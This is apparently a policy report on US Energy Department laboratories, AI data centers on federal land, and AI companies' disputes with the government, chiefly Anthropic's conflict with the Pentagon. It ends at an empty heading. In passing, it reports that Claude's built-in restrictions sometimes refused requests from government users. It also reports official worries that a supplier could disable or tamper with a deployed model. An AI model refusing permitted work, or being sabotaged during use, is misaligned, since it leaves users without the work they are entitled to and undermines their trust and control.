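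The Top500 supercomputer ranking measures 64-bit arithmetic, which physicists need for accurate simulations but AI training does not. Lux can theoretically do 317 petaflops of 64-bit arithmetic and 20,000 petaflops of 8-bit arithmetic. Its rank is therefore a poor guide to how quickly it could train a model.

Solstice would have enough chips for a frontier-size training run once the machine is working. Equinox could also be used for one if nobody else used it for months. This is a change from a few years ago, and it gives some support to the view that the government could build advanced AI at its own laboratories. But the calculation covers only one successful run by a team that already knows exactly what to do.

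### Why chips alone do not make a frontier lab

Most of what such a team would need to know is secret. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in model capabilities. AI companies rarely publish their most important improvements. If a laboratory's methods needed six times as much computing as a company's to reach the same result, its 13-day run on Solstice would take 77 days. If they needed 30 times as much, it would take more than a year.

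Finding better methods also takes a lot of computing. Researchers try many ideas on small models, test the promising ones on larger models, and throw most of them away. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, most of it on research and development. Only a minority of the research computing went to the final training of released models. Kaplan still thinks computing may be the most important resource in AI research, even though the final runs are smaller than outsiders had assumed.

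A finished model also needs computers to run on. If thousands of scientists use it every day, and some run agents for hours, the chips that trained it may have little capacity left to train the next one. A company can buy more chips with revenue from its customers, but a laboratory would have to ask Congress for the money or turn some users away.

In *A critique of the call for public AI*, a response to a 2024 proposal for government-built AI, Lockwood argues that the biggest obstacle is the workforce. He says higher pay alone would not solve the problem, because the best researchers also want a clear mission and a workplace that supports high performers. He expects the government's AI staff to keep leaving for companies until it offers all three.

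Lockwood made that move himself, which may incline him to think that industry is the better place to work, and his evidence is mostly his own experience. But his argument fits what the laboratories are doing. They have asked for access to company models and put modest sums into specialized ones, and there is no sign that they are recruiting a team to compete with OpenAI.

He also sees no need for the government to own every part of the system. The Energy Department has worked with computer companies for decades, and he regards the resulting supercomputers as proof that the department can serve the public without making its own chips. His Lockwood notes suggest sabbaticals and joint appointments so that experts could spend time at both the laboratories and the companies. These arrangements would probably help the laboratories use frontier models well, but they seem less likely to attract the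 few hundred researchers who could build one, since those people would have to leave their employers when they are most valuable.

An emergency could change this. If the companies agreed to a joint project, or the government forced them into one, Solstice would become more useful, but only after the companies' researchers had brought their methods to it.

### How the laboratories compare with private data centers

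The largest private data centers are much larger than anything at the laboratories. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the biggest one in operation, xAI's Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts of power for its computers. That is about five times the estimate for Solstice and more than 100 times the power of the chips in Lux. If all 946 megawatts went to Blackwell chips at 1.8 kilowatts each, Colossus 2 could run about 525,000 of them and complete the 10^26-operation training run in two and a half days.

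The Energy Department counts 230 megawatts for all its supercomputers, about a quarter of what Colossus 2 has. That figure probably overstates what was available in late 2026. The department's total of about four zettaflops almost certainly includes machines that were unfinished then, since Solstice and Equinox would account for 2.2 zettaflops of it.

The gap may be hard to close because the government and the companies want the same hardware. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, reports that the November 2026 Top500 list had the fewest new systems in its 33-year history, while AI data centers absorbed new equipment. The list is incomplete because many companies never enter their AI machines. Even so, a laboratory that wants chips soon has to persuade a supplier to serve it before richer customers, which may partly explain why AMD received a share of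 Lux.

Lockwood gives another reason to expect the companies to stay ahead. If Frontier is late, a few scientists wait another six or twelve months for a record-breaking simulation. In the AI industry, a delay of months can cost a great deal of money, so customers push suppliers much harder. Companies can also build wherever they find space, power and cooling, while the government's choice of site is partly political.

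### Which side is easier to replace

The government depends on AI companies as a group much more than on any one of them. If OpenAI or Google left, the laboratories could turn to the remaining companies. If Nvidia asked too much for its next machine, AMD would be a credible alternative because Oak Ridge has experience with it. If all the leading AI companies left together, the laboratories would still have older copies of some models, their own specialized ones, and models whose weights anyone can download. They could continue much of their science, but they would fall behind the frontier and probably stay there.

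None of the leading AI developers needs a government supercomputer to train its next model. They want some things that only the government has, such as classified test problems and the judgment of weapons scientists, but these matter more for safety testing and government sales than for their main business. The government's scientific data has more commercial value, and a company that wanted to lead in AI for physics or materials would lose something by leaving these partnerships.

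This makes a joint project less likely to grow out of the computing deals alone. The government would be asking companies to pool their best models and far larger data centers in return for access to machines they don't need. It would also lose its current ability to play suppliers off against one another. If the leading developers merged their work into a single consortium, the laboratories would have only one source of frontier models, and their bargaining power would depend on whatever rights Congress had written into the charter.

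## Data centers on Energy Department land

The Energy Department is also offering land for private data centers, some far larger than any at its laboratories. The biggest, at a former uranium enrichment plant near Portsmouth, Ohio, already has OpenAI as its main customer. Owning the land gives the government some control over security and who holds the lease, but it seems to give very little control over the AI.

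### Why developers want these sites

The main attraction is electricity. The old enrichment plants used enormous amounts of it, so heavy power lines already reach them. The Department of Energy advertised this existing equipment, along with faster permits for new power plants, in its *AI Infrastructure on DOE Lands Request for Information*. For Paducah, Kentucky, the site of a second former enrichment plant, it also cites water supplies, fiber-optic cables and ample space.

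Idaho National Laboratory is offering the most land, nearly 44,000 acres. According to Exchange Monitor, a nuclear trade publication, the land includes a tract that the reactor company NuScale studied for a project it canceled in 2023. A developer who wanted nuclear power could presumably reuse some of that study.

Federal land can also free a developer from local zoning. A 95-acre site beside Oak Ridge National Laboratory is exempt, but the department expected a second site nearby to follow the city's industrial zoning. Local politicians may also be friendlier to projects on federal land. Congressman Andy Barr of Kentucky said that state and local officials strongly supported the Paducah project. But both counties around Oak Ridge adopted two-year moratoriums on data centers, though these do not apply inside the city.

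Security is a limited reason to build a data center at Oak Ridge, because a company would have to provide most of its own protection. Neither of the two sites there has its own access restrictions, and the one beside the laboratory is outside the laboratory's fence.

### How the department chose sites and developers

In April 2025 the Energy Department listed 16 candidate sites and asked companies what they would need. According to BIC Magazine, the department hoped to break ground at some of them by the end of that year and have data centers running by the end of 2027. OpenAI wrote in May to express interest.

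The department chose four sites in July 2025: Idaho, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River, a nuclear weapons site in South Carolina. It announced them the day after President Trump signed an order to speed up permits for data centers. Nextgov's *Energy announces first 4 AI data center sites on federal lands* quotes Energy Secretary Chris Wright calling the effort "the next Manhattan Project". Portsmouth was on the list of 16 but not among the four, yet it got a lease before any of them.

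Each site then held its own competition. Idaho asked for proposals in early September, Oak Ridge and Savannah River followed later that month, and Paducah in November. A winning company enters negotiations and must still agree on a lease, arrange financing and a power connection, and wait for the environmental review before it can build.

The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), which sought tenants for land at Oak Ridge, gave the most weight to what the government would get in return and whether the bidder could pay for the project. The project description and the plan for carrying it out counted least.

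By December 2026 the five sites had reached very different stages:

| Site | Developer | Planned data center | New power supply | Announced cost | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth | SB Energy | 10 GW | 10 GW, including 9.2 GW of gas | $33.3 billion for gas plants and $4.2 billion for transmission | First 189 acres leased; local terms under discussion in November 2026 |
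| Paducah | Brookfield, with NextEra supplying power | 1.8 GW | 2 GW of gas and up to 2.6 GW of batteries | More than $100 billion | Partnership announced in July 2026 |
| Savannah River | Amentum | 1 GW | About 2 GW, first gas and later nuclear | Apparently unannounced | Lease negotiations from July 2026 |
| Oak Ridge | None | None | None | None | Proposals turned down for now, August 2026 |
| Idaho | Apparently none announced | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unclear; selection was due in December 2025 |

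### Portsmouth

The Portsmouth project is a partnership between the government, the power company AEP Ohio and SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese group SoftBank. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) describes 10 gigawatts of data centers and the same amount of new generating capacity. Japan is providing the $33.3 billion for the gas plants under its trade deal with the US. A gigawatt can power about 750,000 homes, by the rule of thumb in ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). At that rate, the full campus could use as much electricity as 7.5 million homes, which is more than Ohio has.

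OpenAI joined in August with an agreement for about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity, more than eight times that of xAI's Colossus 2 (OpenAI, 2026). SB Energy will build, own and operate the buildings, and OpenAI will rent them for 20 years (Forster, 2026, *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*). The first 800 megawatts should be ready in 2028, at least a few months after the department's original target for its land, and the rest by 2032.

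According to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*, Nvidia will be the project's only supplier of AI computing equipment and will invest $1.5 billion in the developer, SB Energy. It is also providing credit support for the first 4.25 gigawatts, with its obligations capped at $105 billion. Critics see a risk in AI companies financing their own customers. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, denying that this is circular financing, because OpenAI will pay the lease. According to OpenAI, it and SoftBank each agreed to invest $500 million in SB Energy, which gives OpenAI a stake in the company it is leasing from.

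Much less of the campus is on federal land than the department's announcement suggested. SB Energy's *FAST-41 Initiation Notice*, a request for help with federal permits, places the data center complex on about 2,700 acres of private land next to the government's site. The federal land leased so far is 189 acres, according to the Department of Energy's *Environmental Site Assessment (ESA) of Batch 1 Leased Property* (2026). That is less than 7 percent of the combined area.

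Baxtel's data center directory entry *SB Energy* lists the first of 17 planned buildings on the leased federal land. If OpenAI's 8 gigawatts are divided evenly among the buildings, that one would have about 470 megawatts, more than twice the power estimated for Argonne's Solstice. But Forster reported in August that it was still unclear whether OpenAI's first data centers would be on the federal site. The lease is phased, so SB Energy may add more federal land later.

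In October, according to Baxtel, SB Energy said it would start clearing and grading land within weeks. On November 18, Pike County (2026) published proposed terms for public comment that named OpenAI as the tenant. The county and the company had not yet reached a final agreement.

### Paducah, Savannah River, Oak Ridge and Idaho

The department announced the Paducah campus on July 29, 2026. The investment firm Brookfield will develop and run the data centers, and NextEra Energy will build and own the power plant, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). Private investors are paying for the project. Kentucky's utility regulator still had to approve the power contract, and in late August the department was working to complete the lease.

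The department expects construction to finish in 2031, while Tamborrino (2026) gives 2032 in *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky*. Tamborrino also reports that the 1.8 gigawatts is the campus's total power supply, of which the computers would get about 1.2. No AI company appears to have signed up as a customer. Brookfield could rent the buildings to a frontier lab, a cloud company or several smaller customers.

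Savannah River is at an earlier stage. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) selected the engineering contractor Amentum on July 20, 2026, but this was not a final lease award, according to *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) identifies Amentum's partner as DC BLOX, a data center company. DC BLOX and Google both helped found a group that promotes nuclear power in South Carolina, but that isn't evidence that Google will use the site. The land's military history does not make this a military project, and neither the NNSA nor Amentum has announced that weapons scientists would use the computers.

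For now, the department is turning down proposals for data centers at Oak Ridge. Ben Williams, a department spokesman there, told Pounds that the department would concentrate on the Portsmouth and Paducah leases (*DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*). He gave no other reason and did not rule out data centers at Oak Ridge later.

One of the Oak Ridge sites includes the footprint of K-25, a wartime enrichment plant that was a mile from end to end and is now part of a national historical park. Any new building there would have had to convey the scale of the old one, and the preservation bodies and other parties to an existing agreement would have had to accept the design. The site beside the laboratory had no such requirements, so they alone cannot explain the decision.

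The department expected to announce the winner of its Idaho competition on December 19, 2025, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). It does not appear to have announced one publicly, and it is unclear whether the competition is delayed or over.

### What the lease terms let the government control

The department's announcements do not include the text of the Portsmouth lease. The best public guide to its terms is the Oak Ridge request for proposals, although the department turned down the bids. Other sites' leases may differ.

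Under the Oak Ridge terms, a tenant would have needed the department's written approval to transfer the lease or sublet, and the department could have refused for "any justifiable reason". A developer that rented a building to an AI company would probably have needed this approval, so the department could have kept out a company it disliked. This power would have been little use in a dispute that arose after the department had given its approval.

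Tenants could use the land only for purposes that the lease expressly allowed. The Department of Energy could have used this rule to ban certain kinds of AI training or to require outside safety tests. But the request prohibited only uses that would endanger people, weaken the site's security or conflict with other uses of the land. The department's list of general requirements had no rule about what models a customer could train or who could use them afterward. That list was not exhaustive, so a final lease could have added requirements.

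The rules on foreign influence are much stricter. A bidder had to be a US organization with majority American ownership and control. A tenant would have to keep the department informed about its foreign connections. The department could end the lease, with no right of appeal for the tenant, if it found a serious risk that it could not reduce.

One possible clause would require advance notice before anyone from a "foreign country of concern" had physical or remote access to the equipment, which comes close to controlling who uses the computers. The wording seems aimed mainly at suppliers and repair staff, but it could plausibly cover a Chinese company that rented computing over the internet. It would not restrict what an American company could train.

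SB Energy might not have qualified at Oak Ridge because it is part of a Japanese group, but the government accepted it at Portsmouth. The Oak Ridge rules are therefore not fixed policy for all federal land.

Bidders also had to propose a plan against cyberattacks, break-ins and tampering with supplies. The department could demand changes during the lease and end it if a serious risk remained. These powers bear on Aschenbrenner's worry about stolen model weights, because the department could insist on better-guarded buildings without owning the AI company. It would still have no control over copies of the model elsewhere or over researchers who worked in San Francisco.

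The request does not reserve any computing for the government. Bidders could offer computing time to the department or its researchers under a separate contract or, if the law allowed it, as part of the payment for the land. They had to show that the project would work financially without federal customers. Holland & Knight describes similar terms for Idaho, where applicants could discuss providing computing.

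Ending a lease would be a clumsy way to influence an AI company. The lease would define when the department could end it, and banks would probably insist on narrow conditions before lending billions of dollars. Even if the department could evict SB Energy from its 189 acres, most of the Portsmouth campus would be on land the government does not own.

### What the government receives

The department can take payment in money or, where the law allows, in goods and services. It has not stated the rent in its Portsmouth or Paducah announcements, so it is hard to judge whether taxpayers are getting a fair price. Oak Ridge bidders had to support their offers with evidence from the local property market.

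The clearest benefit is help with cleanup. The Department of Energy (2026) reports that SB Energy will pay for faster cleanup at Portsmouth but gives no amount. The department did not announce a similar payment for Paducah, where it expects its cleanup to cost about $17 billion and last until 2065. Even a small saving there could be worth more than many years of rent.

When an Oak Ridge lease ended, the tenant would have had to restore the land at its own expense. Alternatively, the government could have kept the buildings without paying for them. That option may have limited value, because after 20 years the buildings would need new equipment and probably major repairs.

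The department also expects the projects to provide extra electricity for the public, but the amount would vary widely among the three active projects. Savannah River would have about twice as much generation as its data center needs. Paducah's gas plants would exceed the campus's needs by about 0.2 gigawatts. At Portsmouth, 10 gigawatts of generation would serve 10 gigawatts of data centers, leaving nothing to spare when the computers ran at full power. In an emergency, the Portsmouth developers could help more by reducing their own use, which the department says they will do.

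Another report from Baxtel describes the Portsmouth gas plant as government-owned, but the department's own announcements leave unclear who would own it. If the government does, it could have more bargaining power as OpenAI's electricity supplier than as the owner of a small part of the campus. The contracts for selling the plant's power would still matter more than who owns the plant.

Local governments could receive a lot more money than the department has announced for itself. Under Pike County's draft, each building would be exempt from property taxes for 15 years, and the company would instead pay $1.5 billion if it built all 17 buildings. Another $300 million would go to local bodies, and the company would guarantee between $1.5 billion and $2.25 billion in place of local sales taxes. The county was still negotiating the conditions, and it would receive less if the campus were smaller.

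Under the announced terms, the government gets no shares in the developers, no copy of a model and no guaranteed computing time. Oak Ridge National Laboratory did better with Lux, where half of the computing time goes to the Genesis Mission. The department said Portsmouth "could" support research on fusion, quantum computing and national security, but it announced no commitment from SB Energy or OpenAI to support that research.

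### Objections and the department's replies

#### Power prices

Opponents fear that households will pay for the new power plants and transmission lines that data centers need. The department replies that developers will pay under President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. At Portsmouth, SB Energy is to cover the $4.2 billion of transmission work and pay for its power supply whether or not it uses the power.

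The pledge is a good answer if regulators write it into enforceable contracts and electricity rates, but it is nonbinding, as Tamborrino notes. It also does not fully deal with timing, because OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts at Portsmouth to run mainly on the existing grid. Until enough new plants open, other customers could face higher electricity prices even if they pay nothing toward the new lines.

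#### Public cost

The department describes Paducah as privately funded and required Oak Ridge projects to be viable without federal contributions. However, Oak Ridge bidders could apply for department loans of up to 80 percent of a qualifying project's cost, repayable over up to 30 years. A company that got the land cheaply might lose access to these loans, since the law restricts double subsidies.

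SB Energy does not expect federal financing for its data centers, but the Commerce Department awarded funding for the gas plants from the money Japan promised. Although American taxpayers may not be paying for the plants directly, the government could have spent that money on other projects.

#### Water

Data centers can use a lot of water for cooling. At Oak Ridge, the department required bidders to plan for drought, explain how they would save water, and count the water used to generate their electricity. Tenants could not use the site's groundwater.

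At Portsmouth, OpenAI has given the more detailed reply. It says the buildings will recirculate their cooling water and, after the initial fill, use about as much water as an office building with a similar number of people. OpenAI has promised to publish the data centers' expected water use once the design is final. That promise covers the data centers, but the more than 9 gigawatts of gas plants could need much more water, depending on how the developers cool them.

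#### Contamination

Portsmouth and Paducah are still being cleaned up after decades of uranium enrichment, and Paducah has a large plume of contaminated groundwater. At the K-25 site in Oak Ridge, industrial solvents and radioactive technetium-99 contaminate the groundwater under part of the land on offer. Construction could disturb polluted soil, and toxic vapors could enter buildings.

The Energy Department says it is steadily cleaning up these sites and that new industry will help bring them back into use. Its Oak Ridge rules required protection against vapors and approval for digging at K-25. These precautions seem sensible for a data center, which is a better use for such land than housing. The bigger worry is that the Paducah campus, which could operate for more than 30 years beside an unfinished cleanup, may compete with the cleanup for roads, workers and space.

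#### Environmental review

The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an environmental group based in Knoxville, wants an 18-month national pause on data centers so that governments can write rules on pollution, cost and transparency. The department, by contrast, allowed bidders at Oak Ridge to prepare their own environmental studies, and for K-25 it hoped to rely partly on a 2011 study under which a range of industrial uses had been approved.

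The department would have remained responsible for the final decision, and it promised to check whether each K-25 project fit the 2011 study. But that study cannot have covered the power demand of a modern AI campus, and a developer has an interest in finding little harm. The department would have needed to check the developer's work carefully for the process to deserve much trust.

The private land at Portsmouth falls under a different reviewer, the Army Corps of Engineers. SB Energy applied to the Corps for a permit in May 2026, and the developers also need to study the effects on endangered bats. In June the project joined a federal program that publishes a timetable for permits and coordinates the agencies involved, but does not exempt the project from their reviews. The Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026) describes the program as making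 reviews more predictable.

### Are these sites part of a national AI project?

Portsmouth is the only site with a publicly confirmed frontier AI customer, OpenAI. The Permitting Council calls the site a "frontier training AI data center", so OpenAI may well train some of its most important models there. But the government rents land to an SB Energy affiliate, and OpenAI rents buildings from SB Energy, so OpenAI's main obligations are to a private landlord. Nvidia provides credit support and has an exclusive supply deal, which probably give it more influence over the campus than the Energy Department has.

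The Portsmouth, Paducah and Savannah River projects look like commercial developments on public land, with a stronger national security review than a private landlord would carry out. The department did not mention the Genesis Mission when it announced them, and it placed Paducah in a separate program, American Energy Hubs, which aims to bring industry and power plants to former nuclear sites.

The site beside Oak Ridge National Laboratory would have suited the mission better. The Energy Department wanted it to help meet the laboratory's computing needs from October 2028 and to let American technology companies work together in a "consortium model". This plan could have become a small step toward a joint project, but the department chose larger commercial campuses instead.

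On this evidence, being a landlord adds only a weak source of influence to Cheng and Katzke's list. The Savannah River lease could still change this, since the department and Amentum have not announced final terms. If the lease reserved computing for the government or let officials approve each AI customer, the department would have much more influence there than it seems to have at Portsmouth.

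## What happens when a firm and the government disagree

Of the 24 organizations that signed memorandums in December 2025, only Anthropic appears to have had a public dispute with the government. In February 2026 it refused to drop two limits on how the military could use its AI model Claude, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. The dispute was with the Defense Department, but within days it had also disrupted work for the Energy Department.

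### Anthropic's work for the government

Intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026), which details the history of the dispute. The Defense Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

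Anthropic's project with NNSA was narrower. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that the two teamed up in August 2025 to build a tool that could tell whether someone was using nuclear weapons knowledge from an AI model for harmful ends. The job needs both partners. Anthropic knows how people use its model, but a physics student and a would-be bomb maker may ask similar questions, and the people who best know which questions are alarming work with classified information.

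### The two limits

In fall 2025, the Defense Department wanted to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI could choose a target and fire without a human decision.

Anthropic thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill autonomously, where a mistake could be terrible. It also thought that existing law was not written for what AI can do with data about Americans, and that Claude might collect more about them than its user intended. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the government makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

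The department did not want a supplier to have a veto over lawful operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions if officials called for permission in real time. That would work poorly during a missile attack, and Salem relays a Washington Post report that the talks reached a crisis over a hypothetical attack of that kind. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a real operation, although Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to it. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends the department on similar grounds, arguing that suppliers create operational uncertainty when they keep control over lawful military uses.

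These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from somebody else, and it quickly found a replacement. Soon after the break with Anthropic, Sam Altman announced a deal to put OpenAI's models on the Pentagon's classified network. Altman said the agreement banned domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force, which sound much like Anthropic's limits. The difference may be that the department's law and policy already reflect these principles, according to Altman, so it probably gave up little. In a memo to his staff that the press obtained, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater".

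### The president's order and the Pentagon's designation

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

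Trump posted his order on February 27, about an hour before the deadline. It gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase out Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

The formal designation of March 3 was narrower and excluded Anthropic from supplying products for national security systems. Michael had written the supporting four-page memo the day before. On March 4, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. They did not reach an agreement, and Anthropic sued on March 9.

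### What the order did at the national laboratories

On March 2, the first working day after Trump's post, NNSA told its teams to "pause work" on NNSA-funded projects that used Anthropic's AI and sent the company stop-work orders. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. The pause probably affected the three weapons laboratories most, since NNSA oversees them, but it could have reached NNSA-funded projects elsewhere.

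On March 26, Lin stopped agencies from carrying out the president's order, so it had legal force for less than four weeks. But her injunction did not require any agency to use Claude, and NNSA could still have dropped it for ordinary reasons. It is unclear whether the nuclear safeguard project resumed or whether Lawrence Livermore's staff lost access to Claude. Government lawyers later argued that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts, which suggests that the stop-work orders suspended projects without ending the underlying agreements.

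In her final ruling on August 27, Lin found that eight civilian agencies, including the Energy Department, had acted unlawfully when they stopped using Anthropic's products on the president's order. Anthropic's memorandum with the department seems to have given the company no protection. It won relief in court under the Constitution and the general law on how agencies must act.

Anthropic was still contributing to the Genesis Mission in October 2026, and there is no public sign that it left afterward, so it was probably still a partner in December. It was missing from the Energy Department's list of partners in June. The dispute is the obvious explanation, but Lin's injunction was already in force by then, and the memorandum may have remained in effect throughout. It is also unclear whether Anthropic has ever belonged to the separate Genesis Mission Consortium.

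### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. Challenges under one of them go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. There, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of the three judges sided with the Pentagon.

| Issue | California trial court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
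| Law behind the designation | A defense procurement law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose a supply-chain risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Did Anthropic pose one? | No | Yes |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for public criticism | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | Anthropic got prompt notice and a fair chance to respond |
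| Main effect | Agencies may not carry out the president's order | The Defense Department may keep Claude out of its supply chain |

The two laws define supply-chain risk differently, which may partly explain why the courts disagreed about it. Their disagreement about free speech is harder to explain. Lin relied on the government's own words, including Michael's memo, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown. The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to Claude's reliability. It noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and that the dispute over the overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

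The evidence that Anthropic might sabotage the military was weak. Michael warned in his memo that the company could disable Claude during a war. But Anthropic showed, with evidence no one contradicted, that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the model is running on the department's systems. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Any supplier could do that, and the government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are hard to inspect.

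The Pentagon's worry about reliability was more reasonable. But the refusals that its lawyers repeatedly cited in California involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, not the version made for national security work. Anthropic helped fix the problem. A customer with this worry could test each new version, as the department already did, or switch suppliers, which Lin agreed the department was free to do.

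#### What the appeals ruling could mean for the laboratories

Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law, a supplier's motive does not matter. The majority took "manipulate" to mean arranging or controlling something skillfully, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade group that backed Anthropic in court. A company that openly enforces limits in its contract can therefore count as a supply-chain risk. Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in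 mind.

Henderson's reading seems better. The law lists manipulation after sabotage and the malicious insertion of unwanted functions, which suggests Congress had hostile acts in mind, not license terms. The majority's best answer is that the law's wording is "any person", with no mention of adversaries.

This matters for the Genesis Mission because the 2018 law gives its powers to agency heads generally. If the ruling stands, Energy Secretary Chris Wright could presumably exclude an AI company from his department's contracts because of limits in its license. He would first have to determine in writing that this was necessary for national security and that no milder measure was reasonably available. The law covers purchases, so it might not apply to free computing credits, but the department can decline those without any special power.

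The Pentagon's exclusion could also affect the laboratories directly, because it covers Pentagon contractors and national laboratories do some military work. A laboratory might have to keep Claude out of those projects while using it freely for fusion or materials research.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has overturned rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for that prediction. Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*,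 listed the case as ongoing in mid-November, and the court does not appear to have ruled on the petition by early December.

### Cooperation during the lawsuits

The two sides kept working together while they fought in court. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model, and a project to use it to defend software against attack. It briefed senior officials before releasing Mythos outside the company, gave government partners access, and helped national security customers secure critical software at no charge. Amodei met White House officials on April 17. According to news reports that Lin cites, NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) began deploying the model around then.

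The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk the month before. Lin took the government's interest in Mythos as a sign that it did not really fear sabotage. A defender of the Pentagon could reasonably say that an agency might trust a model to find software flaws without trusting it in combat, but that distinction supports limits on particular uses much better than a ban on nearly everything.

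Anthropic therefore looks more like an independent contractor than a company under soft nationalization. It refused a government demand, kept its two limits and still took part in the Genesis Mission. But it estimated that the full set of restrictions would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its defense-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A smaller company facing such losses might have given in. The injunction prevented much of this loss, and the dispute did not stop Anthropic from going public in November.

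### The delay of OpenAI's GPT-5.6

The government influenced OpenAI more quietly, through the staged release of GPT-5.6 that ended in July 2026. According to Fortune, Altman said OpenAI made many changes during its talks with officials.

No published law or contract seems to have required OpenAI to wait, and under the June executive order, showing new models to the government was voluntary. But officials had stronger tools, such as the export controls they used on Anthropic's models, so OpenAI may not have felt free to refuse. OpenAI also had good reasons to cooperate, since it was discussing a public stake in the company and wanted national rules for frontier AI.

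OpenAI's work at the national laboratories gave officials no formal right to hold back GPT-5.6, and there is no sign that they threatened to end that work. The GPT-5.6 case is closer to soft nationalization than the Anthropic dispute, because the government had a say over when OpenAI could sell its main product to the public.

### The request to pause cryptography research

On December 3, 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data secret. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency made the request weeks earlier and wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. Neither the agency nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied the request when Faisal wrote on December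 4.

The companies issued a joint statement the next day. They said that while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they saw no immediate threat to the public.

The statement confirms part of the background to the newspaper's report but does not settle its main claim. The companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks. Restricted access would fit with the small team the NSA reportedly wanted, but the companies could limit who sees their results and still continue the research. They may have paused without saying so, continued on a smaller scale or turned the request down.

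VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that private talks began in the summer and also involved Google, to a lesser extent. The companies told the NSA and the federal center that tests AI models that they were making much faster progress than expected. Officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all the companies paused, and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. A LessWrong post that reproduces the article under the same title (interstice, 2026) highlights the claim that the NSA had privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. If this is right, the agency has influenced releases as well as research.

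The companies gave the government early warning, though they had no known duty to, and withheld results that would have drawn a lot of attention. But this was a fairly easy case for voluntary cooperation. Neither company would want to be blamed for breaking the security of banks and hospitals, and both seem to have agreed with the NSA that the findings were dangerous. Goodwill was not enough in the dispute over autonomous weapons, where Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about what was dangerous.

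### Whether these disputes make a charter more likely

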